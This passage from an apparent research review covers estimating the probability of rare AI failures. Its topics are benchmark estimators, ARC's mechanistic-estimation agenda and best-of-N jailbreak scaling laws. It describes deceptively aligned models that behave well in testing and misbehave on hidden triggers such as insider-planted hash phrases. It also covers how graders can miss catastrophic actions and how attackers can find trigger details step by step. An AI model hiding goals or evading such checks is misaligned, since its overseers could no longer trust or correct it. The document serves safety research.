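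Neither splitting nor QLD beats a fixed guess on these measures. Always guessing one in ten million, the middle of the benchmark's range, would give a loss of about 4.6 with equal penalties, compared with 17 or more for splitting and 47 or more for QLD. With α = 2, QLD's average loss was at least 8, compared with about 2.6 or less for Wu and Hilton's best constant guess on nearly the same loss. Parulekar and Liu compare their method only with the older estimators, not with a fixed guess.

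The guess has an unfair advantage because it uses the range of the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know. It also gives every target the same probability, while the corrected QLD results show that QLD's output contains information about which targets are more likely. The raw estimates therefore seem more useful for ranking events by probability than for estimating the probability of any one event.

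A tester could try to learn the correction from events common enough to measure. For QLD, this correction would probably be too small, because QLD's bias grows as events get rarer. On the one-layer model, under a loss that penalizes over- and underestimates equally, QLD's loss is equivalent to a constant error of about 80-fold for the most common targets and about 5,000-fold for the rarest.

### Dependence on the assumed tail

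The heaviness of the prior's tails can decide whether splitting works at all. Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model with 12 targets from each of three distributions. They counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal strings, the results were:

| Prior for each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tail) | 0% |
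| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom (the standard choice) | 8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal (lightest tail) | 92% |

The other two distributions were much less sensitive. A version of the prior in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together also removed the single bad miss in the 8% row. Choosing the prior is difficult for the same reason as estimating ξ in peaks-over-threshold, because the ordinary data don't determine the tail well enough. Parulekar and Liu chose their prior by testing it on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which naive sampling can measure. This is reasonable, but the hexadecimal results show that a prior that works on those tokens can still fail on rarer ones.

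Repeating the estimate doesn't expose such errors. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets, and the five answers for a target were usually almost identical. For splitting, the typical spread among the five answers was at most 0.1 powers of ten, while the errors varied between targets by 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten.

Splitting is also slow on this benchmark, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods. By Parulekar and Liu's counts of arithmetic operations, applying it to all 256 targets of one distribution on the two-layer model takes roughly half as much computation as the brute-force run that measured every token at once. Splitting should compare better with brute force on larger models, because it uses only the last step of the network, while brute force has to run all of it.

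### Errors in the true values

The "true" probabilities are themselves estimates. Their standard error is nearly 50% for one-in-a-billion events, which appear only about four times, but it falls to 15% at one in 100 million and 5% at one in ten million.

More than a fifth of the targets appeared fewer than 20 times. Selecting only tokens that appeared at least five times adds a slight bias. A token with a true probability of one in two billion appears that often about 7% of the time, and its recorded probability is then more than twice the true one, so a correct estimate would look too low.

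These errors are small compared with those of the estimators, which are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, but they matter when two methods are about equally accurate. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer clearly beat QLD under equal costs. Splitting's advantage is greatest for rare targets, including those with 50 to 200 appearances, whose true values are known fairly reliably. QLD was better for the most common targets on the two- and four-layer models.

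Brute-force sampling isn't practical for much rarer events, since estimating a one-in-a-billion probability with a 10% error takes about 100 billion samples. Yang and colleagues get better reference values by estimating the probability that a given token appears anywhere in the model's answer, which takes fewer samples. They sample answers normally and, for each one, add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each position up to its first appearance. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability of the event. Every answer contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, so the standard error is only about 1% for their rarest events.

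### From one token to a long answer

With this shortcut, Yang and colleagues could test an estimator on answers of up to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and up to ten tokens from a version of Gemma 2 (2.6 billion). For this estimator, they trained a copy of the model to make the target token more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original, and used the copy as the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

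For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These are the best results so far for such rare events in whole answers, but the training was guided by the probability of the target token itself, which is an unusually good guide. In preliminary experiments, errors were larger when the guide matched the event less closely.

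Neither that guide nor the shortcut is available for harmful answers. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. Whether it did so is a clear yes/no question, but there is no natural score for how close it came. The ideal score for a partly written answer is the probability that the event will eventually happen. Before the first token, this is the same probability the tester wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ of them after only ten tokens. Training a model to predict it would require examples of the failure, which are too rare to collect.

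Liu and colleagues' method from the previous section can work with an imperfect score. It is a form of splitting that uses the model's activations to group partly written answers with similar prospects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers fall into a promising group and together carry 1% of the probability. The method might continue that group with 100 copies, each carrying 0.01%. Since each group's total weight stays the same, the final estimate is right on average however poor the grouping is. A bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, whereas a bad prior biases Parulekar and Liu's estimate. A single run can still miss most of the probability, and the method was tested on stories and harmful answers that were far more common than one in a billion.

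Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their event is unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. They suggest that a benchmark could cover richer behaviour by defining the event partly by a second model's verdict, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in code the first model wrote. ARC adds that QLD and GLD would work unchanged with realistic prompts, while ITGIS requires independent tokens. But QLD relies on a single activation that determines the outcome, whereas a long answer or a series of actions depends on a new activation for every token.

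## Can a failure's probability be estimated without ever finding the failure?

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero because it found no input that produced the target token. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an estimator that still works when every search fails. Its case for one, set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) and in Hilton's 2025 talk, rests on four claims:

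1. Some failures have triggers that no affordable search will find.
2. Adversarial training, the usual way to remove failures, needs examples of them.
3. A calculation from the model's internals may detect a failure without an example.
4. Developers could then train the model to make the calculated probability smaller.

### From finding an input to describing many

ARC worries most about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has harmful aims but behaves well in training and testing so that its developers will release it. It misbehaves only when something in its input indicates that it can succeed, like the model described earlier that waits until 2032.

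In adversarial training, a team searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains the model until those inputs no longer cause failures. If the search finds no such inputs, the team has no examples to train on. Wu and Hilton also note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others, so success against one is weak evidence about the rest.

ARC proposes describing a distribution of inputs that includes a trigger, which is easier than finding the trigger itself. Testers forging newspapers from 2032 can't predict details such as who will be president, so Hilton suggests filling them in at random. Most of the resulting newspapers would look fake, but a few might contain a combination of details that the model accepts, and the testers don't need to know which ones. If three neurons each detect one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an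 estimator could find that structure and calculate how often all three would be active together.

Like Quadratic Logit Decomposition, such a calculation could save samples by treating conditions as independent. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Neyman and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples in total, while waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸.

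The estimate may not need to be accurate. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident, while a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to take one. If the deceptive model took such an action on one in 10¹⁵ inputs and the harmless one on one in 10⁴⁰, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion would still distinguish them.

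### A hash output that nobody can reach

If a model fails only when its input has a particular hash, the probability of failure is easy to estimate, but an example is practically impossible to find. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 random-looking bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, such as 256 zeros.

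Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 output of its prompt is 256 zeros. Neither sampling nor search will ever reveal this. But if we treat the output as 256 fair coin flips, the probability for a random prompt is

2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

This figure, 2⁻²⁵⁶, is exactly the average probability of an output, because the probabilities of all 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs add up to 1. For any single output, it is a best guess. For example, if the prompts were all the 256-bit strings, there would be one prompt per output on average, but a random function would leave about 37% of the outputs with no prompt that produces them, so their true probability would be zero.

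The estimate also assumes that nobody chose the output with a prompt in mind. An insider could hash a secret phrase, build the hash into the model, and type the phrase after release. The coin-flip estimate would still be 1 in 10⁷⁷ for random prompts, but it would not apply to the insider's phrase.

To deal with such triggers, Hilton suggests that the tester define the input distribution as "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", even though nobody can produce such an input. An estimator that follows the model's calculations could then determine that the model misbehaves on all of them.

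### The presumption of independence

The coin-flip calculation is an example of what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call the presumption of independence, which means treating events as independent until someone points out a reason they aren't, and then revising the estimate.

ARC illustrates this with a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true", and it holds only if every clause does. If coin flips decide which variables are true, a clause with three different variables fails one time in eight. Treating C clauses as independent therefore gives

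P(formula holds) ≈ (7/8)^C.

For ARC's example with three clauses, this gives 67%. The true figure is 62.5%, or 20 of the 32 possible settings. The estimate is a little high because no two of those clauses can fail together.

Ignoring a connection can do much more damage. Suppose that 20 clauses all include "x₁ is true" and have no other variable in common. Independence gives (7/8)²⁰, or 7%. But x₁ is true half the time, and then all 20 clauses hold at once, so the correct probability is

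1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4)²⁰ ≈ 50%.

Once someone points out the shared variable, the estimator can consider the two values of x₁ separately and treat the rest as independent. ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks, but with something other than a person to point out such connections.

### The conjecture that calculation can match sampling

Neyman and colleagues conjecture that, given the right explanation of a network's structure, such calculations can always do at least as well as sampling. They call this the matching sampling principle. A network with architecture M and parameters θ takes a context c and an input x, both bit strings, and returns a number M_θ(c, x). The goal is to estimate the average of that number over random x.

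The principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, for which the following hold for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. The running time of G(θ, π, c, ε) is at most a constant times that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
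3. G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over uniformly random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so the estimator has to be as accurate as sampling with about the same amount of compute. Without the context, the problem would have a trivial solution, because the explanation could simply contain the answer.

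"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the conjecture isn't fully precise. Roughly, the estimate must be based on the network's structure, never on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but we test 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ until further analysis of the network gave a reason to expect more ones. This rule makes sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs that testers try, though it seems perverse for ordinary networks.

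Matching the accuracy of sampling is easy for rare events. With N samples and an event of probability p, the expected squared error of sampling is p(1 − p)/N. Always answering zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. An estimator could therefore meet the accuracy condition while ignoring every event too rare for sampling to measure. Neyman and colleagues expect that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured ones, including trained networks, although the conjecture doesn't imply this.

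It also doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation. A second version adds that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using at most a constant times as much computation as the training. If both took the same amount, developing a model would take twice as much computation.

### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has partly done this for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a function to each result, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers drew the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

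Their method, cumulant propagation, doesn't run any inputs through the network. It tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The basic procedure is:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
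2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the new cumulants using the first terms of a series.
4. Keep only cumulants up to a chosen order K, and continue to the last layer, where the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs.

For example, if the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of the output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would only approximate that number.

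Tracking higher orders takes more computation but reduces the error. In a network with n activations per layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed network depth, a small error tolerance, and polynomial activation functions instead of the ReLU.

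In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised them.

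The researchers also tested the method on rare events by replacing the final ReLU with a check on whether a value exceeded 3. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the method had a relative error below 30% while using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Sampling would need about 6 million samples to be that accurate, over 1,000 times as many. The method outperformed every alternative they tried, including always guessing zero, down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million.

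This is evidence that a calculation can reach probabilities far below those that sampling can measure. But the event was only an unusually high value in a network with random weights. The network had no separate trigger like the one in the earlier example of two models with identical test results.

### Why training makes the problem harder

In a wide random network, each input to a ReLU is the sum of many small, mostly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to normal. A few low-order cumulants describe most of its deviation from normal. But training adjusts weights for their combined effect, which can make particular high-order cumulants important.

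The method can miss dependencies among variables if it leaves out higher-order cumulants. For example, let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let c = ab. Every mean and covariance is the same as if all three were independent, so an estimator that stops at the second order would put the chance that all three equal +1 at one in eight. The true chance is one in four, because c is +1 whenever a and b both are. The estimator would need the third-order cumulant to detect this dependence. A trained network could contain dependencies among dozens of activations, and tracking every cumulant of that order would be impossible.

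ARC plans to update an explanation after each training step so that it records which high-order connections matter. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the rule for updating the explanation as the inductive step. It doesn't have this rule yet. Neyman and colleagues report substantial but incomplete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

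The simpler methods can train some networks. Fischer and colleagues (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, tracked means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising a calculated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. Both results are far from estimating the probability of a rare failure in a trained language model.

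ARC's researchers are unsure that their approach will work. Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director estimates a less than even chance that finding an explanation of a network is not much harder than training it, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

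### Connections that the estimator misses

The presumption of independence could fail in exactly the cases where training has created a trigger. ARC itself gives a counterexample to methods that work layer by layer. One layer computes a complicated, random-looking yes/no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but an estimator that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats them as independent coin flips and gives a 50% chance of agreement. If the function had 30 bits of output and agreement caused a catastrophe, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be about one in a billion, even though it would happen on every input.

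ARC argues that an estimator should detect that the two layers compute the same thing, which requires analysing the whole network at once. That may be impossible from the finished weights. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its output for each input. If a network were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of its weights would work. ARC therefore wants to follow the training, when the structure first appears. This would help a developer with a full record of training, but not a company that downloads a finished model from someone it doesn't trust.

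Connections between properties can also lie in the data. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose criticisms ARC recommends, imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be 8 in a trillion. But if just 1% of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the probability would be 2 in a million, 250,000 times higher, and the test prompts would probably not reveal this overlap.

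ARC used to reply that an estimate needs to reflect only the connections the model itself has learned. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what that meant and still couldn't explain it. Winer more recently proposed learning about the inputs by ordinary sampling, because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimised to deceive. This makes it clearer which part of the problem sampling should handle, but rare combinations of inputs remain as hard to sample as before.

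### Inputs that are too broad or too narrow

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could use a very broad input distribution. Completely random text has some chance of containing any trigger, but it also includes inputs on which a harmless model fails by accident or produces output the grader mistakes for a catastrophe. Suppose the grader flags a harmless model once in 10¹² inputs, and flags a deceptive model equally often plus once in 10¹⁵ inputs for a real failure. The two rates differ by only 0.1%, so an estimate would have to be at least that accurate to tell them apart.

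ARC's argument that catastrophes are too complex to happen by accident addresses only part of this, because it covers real catastrophes but not false alarms, which can be simple. ARC accepts that if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the method can't tell the two models apart.

Some triggers are so improbable that even a correct estimate is useless. Matolcsi repeats an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the chance that a random number of the right length is one of them is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. Training the model to reduce that probability would have no noticeable effect. Yet somebody may factor the number one day, and the model could then misbehave when given the factors.

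ARC replies that the estimator should account for whatever the model knows about its future inputs. If the model expects to see the factors eventually, the estimate should reflect that expectation. Matolcsi objects that this requires extracting a belief the model is trying to hide, which is a separate problem that ARC hasn't solved. Estimating probabilities over a distribution of inputs doesn't obviously help with that problem.

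### A catastrophe that a program can recognise

The calculation also needs an exact definition of catastrophe. To provide one, ARC would use a grader built from a weaker but trusted model. The grader would have more computing time and could query the stronger model and run experiments. The estimator would treat the grader as the last part of the network and estimate how often the combined system outputs "catastrophe".

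This grader can be useful even if it misses most catastrophic actions. If it detects only one in 1,000, the estimate is 1,000 times too low but could still be far above the estimate for a harmless model. The method fails if the stronger model can produce catastrophic actions that the grader never detects. ARC hopes eventually to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model selected for looking harmless. Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can yet explain in detail how this would work.

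Errors in the definition or the estimate become more serious once a developer trains a model to lower the estimate. Matolcsi warns that this training could lower the estimate without lowering the real probability. Developers would need an independent check on the estimate, which is difficult to design for a failure that nobody can produce.

### Checking outputs in use

If a grader can recognise catastrophic outputs, a developer could run it on every output and block the bad ones. The developer would not need to estimate the failure's probability, explain the network or guess future inputs. The grader would also catch the RSA-2048 failure when it happened, if it recognised the resulting action. A grader that catches 99% of catastrophic outputs before they take effect reduces the risk by a factor of 100, whatever triggers them.

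ARC sets this option aside because it assumes that the grader takes too many resources to run on every output. That is plausible if the grader must slowly investigate each answer from a chatbot that handles billions of messages a day, but less so if the model makes only a few important decisions, or if a quick first check can select the outputs that need a slow one. ARC also notes that blocking an output can be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative, as might happen when a model controls something that can't simply stop. In that case, the developer needs to know before release that the model won't fail.

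## Does an estimate survive someone searching for failures?

An estimated failure probability holds for one input distribution, and someone who wants a harmful output has no reason to keep to it. They can repeat one request many times, try many ordinary prompts, or use what they know about the model to choose better prompts. A tester can forecast the effect of repetition fairly well, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on what trying ordinary prompts can achieve. But an estimate from ordinary prompts guarantees almost nothing against someone who uses knowledge of the model to choose prompts.

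### Repeating the same request

If a request has elicitation probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1 in 1,000, that is about 10% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000, so a tester who makes only 100 tries will usually see no success. If the tester then estimates p as zero, they will forecast a zero chance of success for any number of tries.

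Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by modelling all the requests together. They assume that the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

A small α puts many requests close to zero. The method has three steps.

1. Make n tries at each request and count the successes.
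2. Find the α and β under which these counts would have been most probable. For one request, the probability of k successes is proportional to B(α + k, β + n − k)/B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function.
3. Average (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution. This gives the share of requests that survive N tries, so

success after N tries = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

For large N, the surviving share falls in proportion to N^(−α). After N tries, the survivors are mostly requests with p below about 1/N, and the Beta distribution puts a share proportional to (1/N)^α in that range. The surviving share therefore falls faster when α is larger. (One passage of the paper mistakenly reverses this.) To make the forecast, Feng and colleagues multiply the share that survived the test by (n/N)^α, which removes β from the calculation.

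They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two target models and two graders. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 tries per request and used 100 of them to predict the success rate after 1,000. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 when they plugged each request's observed success rate into the formula for one request. The next table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the graders.

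| Attacker | Fitted α | Simple forecast | Beta forecast | Measured after 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

ADV-LLM beats text augmentation on a single try, but text augmentation is ahead by the fifteenth. A tester who ranks attacks or defences by single tries can therefore get the order wrong.

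The same fit can forecast how many tries an attacker needs. In three examples based on 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 tries. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These are good forecasts of fairly common failures. The fitted average elicitation probability was about 27% for ADV-LLM in the table and 15% for text augmentation. The forecast extended only ten times as far as the data, and nobody has shown that the method works for a request that succeeds once in a billion tries.

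### Where the Beta assumption could fail

With 100 tries per request, the data hardly distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The shape of the Beta curve in that range is therefore an assumption, and the forecast depends on it more as N grows.

Some requests may never succeed. If a share π of them has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, the success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase, whereas under the plain Beta model it always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes this share, but a limited test can't distinguish impossible requests from very hard ones.

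Nine of the twelve combinations passed their check of the Beta fit. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) also found a poor fit when applying the method to another attack. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try and a long tail of others rarely did, a pattern no single Beta distribution could describe. Feng and colleagues still got competitive forecasts where the fit was poor. Their remaining errors were more often underestimates of the attacker's success, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

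### A power law with a disputed exponent

Feng and colleagues' formula explains a pattern that others had already measured. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that −log(success rate) falls roughly as a power of the number of tries. When the success rate is near 1, −log(success rate) nearly equals the surviving share, so the two laws are the same, with α as the exponent.

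The power law is surprising because the chance that any one request has failed on every try falls exponentially with the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that it comes from averaging over requests. Easy requests tend to succeed early, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of elicitation probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b−1). This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data, with success rising faster than any power law. Every request to it had succeeded within the budget, so there were no very hard requests left.

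The usual way to extrapolate was to draw a straight line through the measured success rates on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this because the points all come from the same samples and differ in precision. A small group of very hard requests can also have no visible effect when samples are few, yet dominate the result when there are many. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to the counts, a few months before Feng and colleagues did, and drew more samples for requests that had not yet succeeded, since those determine the forecast.

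*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed. Biroli attacked two Qwen models by adding random noise to 400 harmful requests. He fitted a five-number statistical model to at most 100 noisy versions of each request, then forecast the surviving share after 10,000. In the statistical model, the average elicitation probabilities are roughly log-normal, with fewer extremely small values than in a Beta distribution. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.09 powers of ten (a factor of 1.2) for both Qwen models, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for the Beta law. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. If Biroli is right, the Beta law predicts too many survivors at large N, which would fit the underestimates that Feng and colleagues report.

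A second dispute is about what happens after very many tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, proved that the surviving share eventually falls exponentially if even the safest requests keep some minimum failure probability. They report this faster fall for weaker models under strong attacks. Biroli attributes such a fall to small data sets, because once only one request is left, the curve is that request's own exponential. In Biroli's data, the change to an exponential fall did come later when the set contained more requests. But Biroli tested only random noise, not the crafted attacks that Halder and colleagues used, so both explanations could be correct.

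The grader's false alarms add up over repeated tries here too. In a blind check of answers from one Qwen model, people found that only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main grader were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter grader. Biroli's law forecast well with either grader, but it forecast the rate of flagged answers rather than harmful ones.

### Trying more ordinary prompts

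Suppose someone draws n prompts from the tester's own input distribution and gets one answer to each. If a random prompt yields a harmful answer with probability P, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at most nP, because the chance that any of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. If P is one in a billion, a million prompts have at most a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. But if a thousand people each try a million prompts, they make a billion tries in total, and the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 63%. If the failure depends on the prompt, that person can then publish the prompt.

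The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of P. Suppose a test of 10,000 samples finds no failures, which is consistent with a P as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 tries would succeed 95% of the time. To keep the same attacker's chance of success below 1%, the tester needs 3 million samples with no failures, or 300 for every try the attacker can make.

The limit also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from the results. Suppose a failure requires three details in the prompt, and a random prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right. Random prompts succeed about once in a billion tries. But if the model's answers reveal when a single detail is right, the attacker can find the details one at a time in about 3,000 tries. Multilevel splitting saves samples in the same way, so a score that helps a tester reach a rare failure would also help an attacker.

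### Two limits on a directed search

An attacker who chooses prompts replaces the tester's input distribution P with another distribution, Q. Write A for the event that the output is harmful, and a(x) for the elicitation probability of the prompt x. If no prompt is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then

Q(A) = Σ Q(x)a(x) ≤ Σ M × P(x)a(x) = M × P(A).

This bound is useful for ordinary changes in usage. If a news story makes some requests five times as common, and no prompt's frequency rises by more than that factor, the risk rises at most fivefold. The bound also covers someone who draws 25 random prompts and sends one of them, because no rule for choosing can make any prompt more than 25 times as likely.

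A deliberate attacker can make one prompt many orders of magnitude more likely than it was under P, so M may be too large to give a useful bound. A weaker condition limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over the attacker's prompts. K is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

To get a limit from K, sort the outcomes into harmful and harmless. Sorting can only reduce the divergence, so with q = Q(A) and p = P(A),

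q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

Separating the terms gives

q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(q) ≤ K,

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes/no event. H(q) is never more than ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Therefore

Q(A) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/P(A)).

If P(A) is one in a billion, ln(1/P(A)) is 20.7, so a divergence of 10 nats allows the failure a probability of up to 10.7/20.7, or 52%, under Q. The table compares this bound with the one from a stricter condition, which requires ln(Q(x)/P(x)) to stay below K for every prompt, not just on average.

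| K, in nats | Highest Q(A) if K limits the average | Highest Q(A) if K limits every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 5 | 27% | 150 in a billion |
| 10 | 52% | 22 in a million |
| 20 | 99.9% | 49% |

The columns differ so much because an attacker can use the whole divergence to make failures more likely. Someone who sends ordinary prompts 48% of the time and prompts that cause the failure 52% of the time has a divergence of almost exactly 10 nats. An attacker can therefore reach the 52% bound, so no proof could lower it much.

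Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to certainty takes 20.7 nats of information, or about 30 bits. That is the information in 30 yes/no answers, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. A trigger made of three words, each from a list of 1,000, also contains about 30 bits. An insider who knows the words can trigger the output on the first try, whereas a blind search takes about a billion tries.

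Anyone who can write their own prompt can easily exceed 20.7 nats. If each token of ordinary text carries about 3 nats (a rough assumption), seven freely chosen tokens are enough, and the formula then rules nothing out.

Both formulas give upper bounds that an attacker may be unable to reach. In the "diffuse" model from the earlier example, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing prompts. On a single try, an attacker's chance of success is at most the highest elicitation probability of any prompt. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a random batch of prompts, but a directed search can reach prompts that no random batch of practical size would contain.

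### Heavy tails and the severity of the result

The limits above concern how often an output passes a fixed level of severity. How severe the outputs can get on average depends on the shape of the tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked this out for a different problem, chatbot training, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They also penalise the chatbot for diverging from its original version, so that it doesn't exploit errors in the scores.

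Whether the penalty works depends on those errors. Suppose the trained chatbot gives answers that score above some high level t with probability c/t. This raises its average score by about c or more, and the divergence it costs is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t)/P(S > t)),

where P(S > t) is how often the original chatbot scored above t. Take c = 10. With a heavy tail, P(S > t) = 1/t², the cost is 0.09 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0002 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, P(S > t) = e^(−t), it is about 10 nats at both levels.

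Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average score with almost no divergence. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the scores, its answers may be no better than before. With light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the average score.

For an attacker, the relevant quantity is severity rather than the score. If severity has a heavy tail, a small shift in the prompts can raise the average harm without limit, even though the probability of exceeding any given level stays below the ceiling. A positive shape parameter ξ, which means the tail is heavy, is therefore more concerning under attack than in ordinary use.

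Kwa and colleagues also examined two open scoring models, with up to 30,000 texts each, and found mostly light tails, though one set of plots was ambiguous. They searched directly for high-scoring text and found only examples that a chatbot would almost never write. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02. The evidence on tail shape looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Zhou has since shown how much a fitted shape can change with the scale and the threshold, even with 30,000 outputs. The evidence also doesn't cover the scores that developers use today.

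### Ordinary rewording

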